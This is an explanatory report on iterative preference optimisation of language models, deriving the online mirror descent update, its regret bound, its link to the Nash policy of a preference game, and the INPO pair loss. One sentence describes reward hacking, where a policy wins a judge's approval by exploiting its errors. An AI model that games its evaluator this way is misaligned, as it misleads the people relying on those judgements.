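# Online mirror descent in iterative preference optimisation: how the step size affects training stability

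## What is iterative preference optimisation, and what can go wrong in it?

Iterative preference optimisation trains a language model, in rounds, to give answers that people prefer. In each round, the model writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts, a judge picks the better response in each pair, and a training algorithm uses those choices to adjust the model. The adjusted model then writes the pairs for the next round. Developers use such methods late in training a chat assistant, once the model writes fluently and has been trained on examples of good answers. Online mirror descent, a method from the mathematics of repeated decisions, gives one rule for adjusting the model. Its central parameter is the step size η. A larger η lets the model change more in a single round.

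### Policies, pairs and judges

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This distribution is the model's policy, $\pi$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$. The notation omits the prompt because the same mathematics applies to each prompt separately. Training changes the network's weights and therefore its policy; $\pi_t$ is the policy at round $t$.

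A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the one a judge preferred labelled $y_w$ (winner) and the other $y_l$ (loser). People disagree, so the label is best treated as random. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines $P(y \succ y')$ as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The win rate $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the average of this probability over responses $y'$ drawn from a policy $\pi$.

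Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and every round needs new ones, so a trained model often judges the responses instead. A reward model reads one response at a time and gives it a score. A preference model reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first beats the second. Either can inherit human disagreement from its training data, and model judges add further inconsistencies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often a judge's verdicts on three responses failed to form a consistent order. This happened on about 4% to 8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, partly because the order in which the responses were shown affected the verdict. Both judges date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

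### The reference policy and the reward objective

A policy that chases the judge's approval without limit tends to end up in territory where the judge is unreliable. Most methods therefore penalise distance from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

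Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference (nats are the units used with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$ nats, and if B's probability falls to zero it is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, but in this example it can't exceed $\log 2$ nats, so a strong enough preference signal can outweigh it.

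To turn pairwise choices into something a model can maximise, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a single score, or reward, $r(y)$, and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward, less the penalty:

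$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\tau$ is the reference penalty. This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\tau)$, which reweights the reference policy towards high-reward responses, more strongly when $\tau$ is smaller. In the two-response example, a reward lead of 1.39 for A gives odds of 4 to 1 when $\tau = 1$, and about a million to 1 when $\tau = 0.1$.

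Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved that formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, which left a loss in the policy alone:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w, y_l)} \left[\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

(τ here is β in the original paper.) The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, compared with the reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning, and many later methods also rearrange an exact solution into a loss.

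### From a fixed dataset to rounds

DPO in its original form is offline. The developers gather one set of preference pairs, often a public one written by another model, and train only on that set. The data stay the same as the policy changes during training. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, point out that a policy can reach a low loss on the fixed pairs while favouring responses outside them, about which the data hold no information.

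Training in rounds replaces the stale pairs with fresh ones. The loop in Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, is typical:

1. Start with $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy $\pi_t$.
3. Ask the judge for the winner of each pair.
4. Minimise a loss on these pairs to obtain $\pi_{t+1}$, and return to step 2.

The experiments ran three rounds on a model with 8 billion parameters, with new prompts each round. The model wrote eight responses per prompt, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons picked a best and a worst. The pair entered the training set only if the best also beat the worst head to head. Selecting pairs like this is common in practice and gives a clearer signal than using two random responses, but the theory holds only for random pairs.

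### Where a single reward fails

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each response a single reward and assumes that a majority prefers the response with the higher reward. The preferences of a group can easily violate this assumption. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward that matched these majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues prove that, ties aside, some reward reproduces all the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

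Matching the preference probabilities is harder than matching only which response is preferred. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that differences of scores must sum to zero around any three responses. In the cycle above, each log-odds is $\log 2$, so they sum to about 2.08 instead. A population's preferences can also violate this condition without forming a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C about 84% of the time, but real judges may not prefer A that often. When they don't, neither a larger network nor more labels will remove the resulting error.

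It is much less clear how often real preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues show that if judges' rankings are random enough, the probability of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. Cycles can also arise when different comparisons depend on different qualities. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a synthetic dataset this way, with each of three responses beating another on a different criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements on AI-generated graphics, cycles appeared at or below the 21% rate that purely random rankings would produce, on all nine criteria. That pattern suggests a weak shared taste plus noise, which a single score can describe fairly well. The result may not carry over to text, and a rate below chance can still include some cycles. Still, the case for going beyond rewards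 rests more on what they cannot represent in principle than on any demonstration that cycles dominate human judgement.

### The preference game

Munos and colleagues proposed dropping the reward and treating training as a game between two policies. Each player picks a policy, and the first player's payoff is its win rate, adjusted for how far each side has strayed from the reference:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

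This preference game provably has exactly one equilibrium, and by symmetry both players use the same policy there, called the Nash policy $\pi^*$. With the penalty included, its payoff is at least one half against every opponent, so no other policy beats it. The Nash policy exists whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

In the three-way cycle, with no penalty, the Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third. Munos and colleagues use a similar population, made up of three types of people, to compare the Nash policy with the policy that maximises reward. If one type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the reward-maximising policy always gives the same single response. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, that policy switches to a different single response. The Nash policy has probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in the first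 case and changes only slightly in the second. However, Liu and colleagues prove that when one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives that response.

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this target. It is the highest payoff that any opponent can get against the policy, minus the lowest payoff that the policy can get against any opponent. Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the best opponent's payoff, minus one:

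$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = 2\,\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi) - 1$$

In the cycle, a policy that always answers A loses two thirds of the time to one that always answers C, so its gap is 1/3. The equal mixture has a gap of zero, which only the Nash policy can have.

Calandriello and colleagues give a condition that identifies the Nash policy, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big)$. It resembles the earlier solution with a win rate in place of the reward, but $\pi^*$ appears on both sides. The quality of a response depends on the responses it is compared with, and these change as the policy learns, so training proceeds in rounds.

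### Swinging and over-fitting

Two failures threaten this procedure, and both depend on how far a single round carries the policy.

One problem is that the policy can swing from round to round. Zhang and colleagues warn that the obvious greedy method, which moves each round to the best possible reply to the current policy, is unstable. In the cycle, if the current policy always answers A, the best reply is always C; the best reply to that is B, and the best reply to B is A again. Each new policy beats its predecessor two thirds of the time, so a developer who tracked only that number would see steady progress, even though the duality gap stayed at 1/3 throughout. The greedy method can keep cycling even when one response beats all the others. If we add a fourth response, D, that beats each of the others 55% of the time, D becomes the Nash policy, but the greedy method never finds it, because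 some other response always beats the current one by more. Munos and colleagues note that more cautious learning methods can also circle the Nash policy without reaching it. The answers people get then depend on the round in which training stopped, and in the cycle a two-thirds majority would always have preferred a different answer.

The other failure is overfitting, in which the policy learns the particular labels in a finite dataset rather than the preferences of the population they came from. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. Three independent labels will all agree with that majority about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and many datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for a pair often show no disagreement. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that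 DPO can then drive the losing response's probability to zero however large τ is. This is an instance of a problem that Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call well known.

Fresh data in later rounds can correct some of these errors, but only among responses that the policy still generates. Once the policy gives a response almost no probability, that response stops appearing in new pairs, so the judge can no longer mark it as preferred.

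## How does online mirror descent update a policy?

Online mirror descent comes from online learning, which studies decisions made in rounds. In round $t$, the learner makes a choice, then sees a loss function $\ell_t$ and incurs the loss of that choice. The losses may change in any way from round to round, even if an adversary chooses them. The theory therefore covers the preference game, where the value of a response changes whenever the opposing policy does.

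### Regret

When losses can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can promise a low total. Online learning instead compares the learner with a fixed policy $u$ that faces the same losses. The difference is the regret:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u)$$

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls an algorithm no-regret if its average regret per round against every fixed $u$ tends to zero or below as the number of rounds $T$ grows.

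The greedy method fails this test. In the three-way cycle with the extra response D, which beats each of the others 55% of the time, the greedy learner keeps moving through A, C and B. If the loss is minus the win rate against the current policy, the learner scores exactly 0.5 in every round because it is compared with itself. Always answering D would have scored 0.55 against the same opponents, so the regret grows by 0.05 per round for as long as training runs.

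### Mirror descent and the choice of distance

A low-regret algorithm has to learn from the latest loss without relying on it too heavily, because the next loss may differ. Mirror descent handles this with a trade-off:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; \langle g_t, \pi \rangle + \frac{1}{\eta} B_\psi(\pi; \pi_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$ at $\pi_t$, and $\langle g_t, \pi \rangle = \sum_y g_t(y)\pi(y)$ is a linear approximation of the loss. The approximation is good only near $\pi_t$, so the second term penalises moving away from it. A larger $\eta$ reduces this penalty. Some papers, such as *The Hidden Cost of Approximation in Online Mirror Descent* (Schlisselberg, Sherman and colleagues, 2026), multiply the whole objective by $\eta$, which doesn't change the minimiser.

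The charge $B_\psi$ is a Bregman divergence, which any smooth, strictly convex function $\psi$ generates:

$$B_\psi(\pi; \pi') = \psi(\pi) - \psi(\pi') - \langle \nabla\psi(\pi'), \pi - \pi' \rangle$$

The Bregman divergence measures how far $\psi$ at $\pi$ lies above its tangent at $\pi'$. With $\psi(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\|\pi\|_2^2$, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance, and mirror descent becomes ordinary gradient descent. With the negative entropy, $\psi(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, it is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin introduced mirror descent in 1983, and Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle rewrote it in terms of the Bregman divergence in 2003.

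The two distances give different values for the same shift in probability. Suppose a policy over two responses moves 0.1 of its probability from the second to the first. Half the squared Euclidean distance is 0.01 wherever the policy starts. The KL divergence is 0.02 nats for a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), but 0.11 nats for a move from (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0), which removes the second response altogether.

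KL also works better with a large number of options, which matters when the options are all the responses a language model could write. In Orabona's comparison for $d$ options, the KL version's regret bound is, ignoring constants, between $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ and $\sqrt{\log d}$ times the Euclidean one, depending on the gradients. For a million options, the KL bound ranges from about 270 times smaller to about 4 times larger.

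### The multiplicative-weights rule

With KL as the distance, the minimisation has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a constant $c$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$g_t(y) + \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ and absorbing everything that is the same for all responses into the normalisation leaves

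$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp(-\eta\, g_t(y))$$

The update multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on its loss. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes mirror descent as a gradient step in a transformed ("mirrored") space, followed by a return to the original one. For negative entropy, the transformation is essentially the logarithm, so the learner subtracts $\eta g_t(y)$ from each log-probability and renormalises.

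The rule predates its use in preference optimisation. In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) introduced Hedge, which adapts a weight-updating method by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth to general decisions. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), Freund and Schapire used an essentially equivalent algorithm to play repeated games. With $n$ options and losses between 0 and 1, this algorithm's average loss over $T$ rounds exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log n / T}$.

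### The update for the preference game

In the preference game, the learner at round $t$ plays against its own current policy. Zhang and colleagues take as the loss of a candidate policy $\pi$ its negative win rate plus the reference penalty:

$$\ell_t(\pi) = -P(\pi \succ \pi_t) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The win rate is linear in $\pi$, so its derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ is simply $P(y \succ \pi_t)$. The derivative of the penalty adds a log-ratio. At $\pi = \pi_t$, the gradient is

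$$g_t(y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \tau - P(y \succ \pi_t)$$

Putting this into the multiplicative-weights rule gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\; \exp\big(\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)\big) \left(\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{-\eta\tau} e^{-\eta\tau}$$

The last factor is the same for every response, so it disappears in the normalisation. Collecting the powers of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces the update on which the rest of the subject builds:

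$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\; \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

The first two factors form a weighted geometric average of the previous policy and the reference policy, with weight $\eta\tau$ on the reference. The third factor adds the new preference information. If one response has a win rate 0.1 higher than another's, this factor multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{0.1\eta}$, which is about 1.1 when $\eta = 1$ and about 7.4 when $\eta = 20$.

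The two anchors do different jobs. Staying near $\pi_t$ keeps the updates stable: the judge compared responses with those of $\pi_t$, and the win rates lose their relevance once the policy has moved far from it. Staying near $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ guards against reward hacking, in which a policy earns approval by exploiting the judge's errors. The first anchor cannot do the second job, because many short steps can add up to a long journey. Starting from $\pi_1 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and applying the update repeatedly makes this visible:

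$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} (1-\eta\tau)^{t-s}\, P(y \succ \pi_s) + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the same for all responses. The policy is the reference policy plus a running total of past win rates, in which older rounds count for less. With $\eta\tau = 1/3$, each round's evidence loses a third of its weight every time a new round arrives. The weights, including the factor $\eta$, never sum to more than $1/\tau$, so no pair of responses can drift more than $1/\tau$ from its reference log-ratio (provided $\eta\tau \le 1$). Without the reference penalty, every round counts fully and the drift has no limit, however small $\eta$ is.

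If $\tau = 0$ and the opponent never changes, $T$ rounds with step size $\eta$ produce exactly the same policy as one round with step size $\eta T$. This policy is also the exact solution with a reference penalty of $1/(\eta T)$. For linear losses, Paik and colleagues note this equivalence between stopping early and penalising explicitly. It does not hold in self-play, because the opponent changes after every round.

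The step size $\eta$ affects the path the policy takes but not its target, which depends on $\tau$. If the update leaves a policy $\pi^*$ unchanged, then $\pi^*(y)^{\eta\tau} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\exp(\eta P(y \succ \pi^*))$. Raising both sides to the power $1/(\eta\tau)$ cancels $\eta$ and gives $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau)$, the condition that identifies the Nash policy.

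### The greedy update as a special case

When $\eta\tau = 1$, the exponent on $\pi_t$ is zero and the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\big(P(y \succ \pi_t)/\tau\big)$$

When $\eta\tau = 1$, the update is the best reply to $\pi_t$ in the game with the penalty included, which is the regularised form of the greedy method. The previous policy then affects the update only as the opponent. When $\eta\tau > 1$, the exponent on $\pi_t$ is negative, so being likely under $\pi_t$ counts against a response. The sensible range is therefore $0 < \eta\tau \le 1$. Without a reference penalty, the greedy update is the limit as $\eta \to \infty$, and it puts all the probability on the response with the highest win rate.

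### One update in numbers

In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, and $\tau = 0.05$. By symmetry, the Nash policy also gives each response a probability of 1/3. If the current policy gives A 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, the win rate of A against this policy is $0.6 \times \frac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{2}{3} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.533$. The win rates of B and C are calculated in the same way.

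With a small step of $\eta = 2$, the share of the reference is $\eta\tau = 0.1$. Without the reference factor, which is the same for all three, the weights are $0.6^{0.9} \times e^{2 \times 0.533} \approx 1.83$ for A, 0.78 for B and 0.38 for C. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities. With a large step of $\eta = 20$, $\eta\tau = 1$ and the update is greedy.

| Response | Current policy | Win rate against it | New policy, η = 2 | New policy, η = 20 |
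|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.533 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.417 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The large step overshoots the Nash policy. The KL divergence from the Nash policy to the current one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t)$, is 0.24 nats. The small step reduces it to 0.20, while the large step doubles it to 0.48, mainly because B's probability falls close to zero. The large step still produces a policy that beats the current one more often, 53.8% of the time compared with 50.5% for the small step.

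The duality gap rises from 0.068 to 0.070 after the small step and to 0.083 after the large one, so even the small step makes the policy slightly worse by this measure. A single small update may not make the policy harder to beat, because the classical guarantee applies to the average over many rounds.

### The regret bound

The guarantee starts from an inequality for one round. For any fixed policy $u$,

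$$\eta\,\langle g_t, \pi_t - u \rangle \le \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\|g_t\|_\infty^2$$

where $\|g_t\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of the gradient. If the learner did worse than $u$ in this round, then either the update brought it closer to $u$ or the loss is small enough for the last term to cover. Adding up the rounds cancels all the intermediate divergences, and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound in Orabona's book:

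$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle g_t, \pi_t - u \rangle \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|g_t\|_\infty^2$$

Because $\ell_t$ is convex, the left side is at least as large as the regret. Setting $u = \pi^*$ gives the regret against the Nash policy. The first term on the right accounts for the regret that builds up while the learner moves towards $u$, which is greater when it starts far away and takes small steps. The second term accounts for the regret from large steps, which change the policy too much in response to each round's loss.

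Let $D$ be an upper limit on $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, \pi_1)$ and $G$ an upper limit on the size of the gradient entries. The bound is then $D/\eta + \eta G^2 T/2$, which is smallest when its two terms are equal:

$$\eta = \frac{1}{G}\sqrt{\frac{2D}{T}}, \qquad \mathrm{Regret}_T(u) \le G\sqrt{2DT}$$

The balancing step size and the average regret both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. By this reasoning, a developer who plans four times as many rounds should halve $\eta$.

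The gradient contains the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, so the limit $G$ exists only if that log-ratio stays bounded. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does. For the exact update, however, the running total above implies that no log-ratio exceeds $1/\tau$ in size. Subtracting a constant from every entry of the gradient changes neither the update nor the regret, so one can centre the entries around zero, and $G = 1$ is then enough. With no reference penalty, $G = 1/2$ is enough.

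### From low regret to the Nash policy

If a learner has low regret when it plays against itself, the average of its policies over $T$ rounds, $\bar\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$, must be hard to beat. To use this average policy, a developer would pick one of the $T$ rounds at random for each prompt and answer with that round's model.

The argument compares the learner with an arbitrary challenger $\pi$. In every round, the learner's win rate against itself is exactly one half. The challenger's average win rate over the rounds equals its win rate against $\bar\pi$, because win rates are linear in the opponent. The average regret against $\pi$ is therefore

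$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \frac{1}{2} - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{\tau}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL divergence is convex, so the average divergence of the policies is at least the divergence of their average. Replacing the last term by $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ can only lower the expression, and the result is exactly $J(\pi, \bar\pi) - \frac{1}{2}$. No challenger can therefore gain more than the average regret above one half. The duality gap is twice the best challenger's advantage, so

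$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\bar\pi) \le \frac{2}{T}\max_{\pi}\mathrm{Regret}_T(\pi) \le 2G\sqrt{\frac{2D}{T}}$$

Freund and Schapire used the same kind of averaging in 1996 to solve zero-sum games approximately and to prove von Neumann's theorem that such games have a value. Their learner faced an opponent that always chose the most damaging reply. The preference game is symmetric between the two players, so a single learner can play both sides.

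The regret must be low against the strongest challenger to $\bar\pi$, whichever policy that is, so $D$, and with it the size of the guarantee, has to account for that challenger as well as the Nash policy. The reference penalty keeps $D$ finite, because a best reply can gain at most 1 in win rate and so never diverges from the reference policy by more than $1/\tau$ nats.

Even in small problems, the bound becomes informative only after many rounds. With eight responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and no penalty, $D = \log 8 \approx 2.08$, $G = 1/2$, and the gap is at most about $2.04/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is about 0.20 after 100 rounds with $\eta \approx 0.41$, and reaching 0.10 takes about 400 rounds at half that step size. After three rounds, the number in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the bound is 1.18, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1 without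 a penalty. The actual policy may be much better than this worst-case guarantee, but the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rule gives little practical help with a three-round schedule.

The result also covers only $\bar\pi$. Munos and colleagues point out that storing every round's model takes a lot of memory at the scale of language models. Developers normally keep the last one, and the result does not establish whether that policy also approaches the Nash policy.

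### Converting other papers' step sizes

Papers differ in where they put $\eta$. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), Zhang and colleagues' method, multiplies the KL divergence to the last policy by $\eta$, so a larger value means a smaller update. Munos and colleagues use $\eta$ as this report does in their method, Nash-MD, but write $\mu$ for the reference policy. Nash-MD measures win rates against the geometric average of $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas plain mirror descent measures them against $\pi_t$. Sampling exactly from that average is intractable for a language model, so Nash-MD approximates it in practice.

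In reinforcement learning, the same kind of update is called policy mirror descent, with rewards in place of win rates. Its notation varies, but if $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL divergence to the last policy, then $\eta = 1/\lambda$. Some versions also include a reference penalty and keep it exact instead of using a linear approximation. The solution then has the same three factors as before, with a somewhat smaller effective step of $1/(\lambda + \tau)$.

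| Source of the notation | Its parameter | η as used here | Share of the reference, ητ |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | η(INPO), weight on KL to the last policy | 1/η(INPO) | τ/η(INPO) |
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | η, weight on the win rate | η | ητ |
| Policy mirror descent, no reference penalty | λ, weight on KL to the last policy | 1/λ | 0 |
| Policy mirror descent, exact reference penalty | λ, as above | 1/(λ + τ) | τ/(λ + τ) |

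Zhang and colleagues trained with $\eta_{\text{INPO}} = 0.005$ and a $\tau$ one third as large, which converts to a step size of 200 with $\eta\tau = 1/3$ in the convention used here. With that step size, an exact update would multiply the odds of one response over another by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, if its win rate were 0.1 higher. A short round of training on a network does not carry out the exact update, so the real policy may move much less.

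## How does the update become a loss on preference pairs?

The mirror descent update is impossible to apply directly to a language model. It gives each new probability only up to a normalising constant, and finding that constant means summing over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. The update also requires the win rate $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ of every response. Even rough estimates take many calls to the judge, since comparing eight sampled responses with one another takes 28 calls for every prompt.

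INPO (Zhang et al.) avoids both computations by training the network on a loss whose exact minimiser is $\pi_{t+1}$. The loss requires only pairs of responses, with one preference label per pair.

### Cancelling the sum

Let $Z_t$ be the normalising constant. The logarithm of the update is

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta P(y \succ \pi_t) - \log Z_t$$

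The constant is the same for every response, so it disappears when we subtract the same equation for a second response $y'$. (DPO removes its own normalising constant in the same way.) To keep the result short, Zhang and colleagues define, for any candidate policy $\pi$,

$$h_t(\pi, y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}$$

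The two subtracted terms are the log-ratio that the pair would have under the weighted geometric average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_t$. So $h_t$ measures how much further the candidate separates the two responses than the anchors alone would. It is cheap to compute, because a language model gets the log-probability of a given response by adding up those of its tokens. The update now reads

$$h_t(\pi_{t+1}, y, y') = \eta\,\big[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)\big]$$

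for every pair. Squaring the mismatch between the two sides gives a loss:

$$L_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_t}\Big[\big(h_t(\pi, y, y') - \eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Among policies that give positive probability to the same responses as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the loss is zero only at $\pi_{t+1}$. A loss of zero fixes the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses, and because the probabilities sum to one, these ratios determine the whole policy. The loss no longer contains the sum, but it still contains the win rates.

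### Replacing win rates with labels

Zhang and colleagues replace the win-rate difference with a constant. The policy $\pi_t$ writes two responses independently, the judge labels one the winner $y_w$ and the other the loser $y_l$, and the loss is

$$L_t^{\text{pair}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big]$$

In the paper's notation, the target is $1/(2\eta_{\text{INPO}})$, whether the winner was far better or won by luck. The loss still works because a response with a high win rate is labelled the winner more often, so the label frequencies show how strongly it is preferred.

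The proof compares the two losses term by term. We write $p(y)$ for $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ and split $h_t$ into $f(y) - f(y')$, where $f(y) = \log\pi(y) - \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y)$. When we expand the squares, both losses contain the average of $h_t^2$, which doesn't depend on the order of the pair. Both also contain a term that doesn't involve $\pi$, so their dependence on $\pi$ could differ only in the cross terms.

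In $L_t$, the cross term is $-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(f(y)-f(y'))(p(y)-p(y'))]$. The two responses are independent and the average of $p$ is one half, because a policy wins half the time against itself. Multiplying out therefore gives

$$-2\eta\,\big(2\,\mathbb{E}[f p] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

In the pair loss, the cross term is $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l)]$. The judge picks $y$ with probability $P(y \succ y')$, and $h_t$ changes sign when the responses swap places, so this equals $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[(2P(y \succ y') - 1)(f(y) - f(y'))]$. Averaging over the opponent turns $P(y \succ y')$ into $p(y)$ in the part with $f(y)$, and into $1 - p(y')$ in the part with $f(y')$. The two parts are then equal, and together they give

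$$-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(2p - 1)] = -2\eta\,\big(2\,\mathbb{E}[f p] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

which is the same as before. Collecting the leftover constants gives $L_t^{\text{pair}} = L_t + \eta^2/4 - 2\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$, where the variance is over responses from $\pi_t$. The two losses have the same minimiser and, for fixed pairs of anchors, the same gradient everywhere.

The role of the step size is easier to see after expanding the square in the pair loss, dropping the constant and dividing by $\eta$:

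$$\frac{1}{\eta}\, h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l)^2 - h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l)$$

The first term penalises separation between the winner and the loser at a rate of $1/\eta$, just as mirror descent penalises distance. The second term rewards that separation without limit. Calandriello and colleagues use this form in their code for a related loss.

### Why both responses must come from the current policy

$L_t$ has the same minimiser for any sampling distribution that covers all the responses, because its target includes the win rates. The pair loss doesn't include them, so minimising it recovers them from the comparisons in the data, and the responses that each response is compared with must be sampled from $\pi_t$. If both responses came from some other policy $\mu$, the same algebra would produce an update based on win rates against $\mu$.

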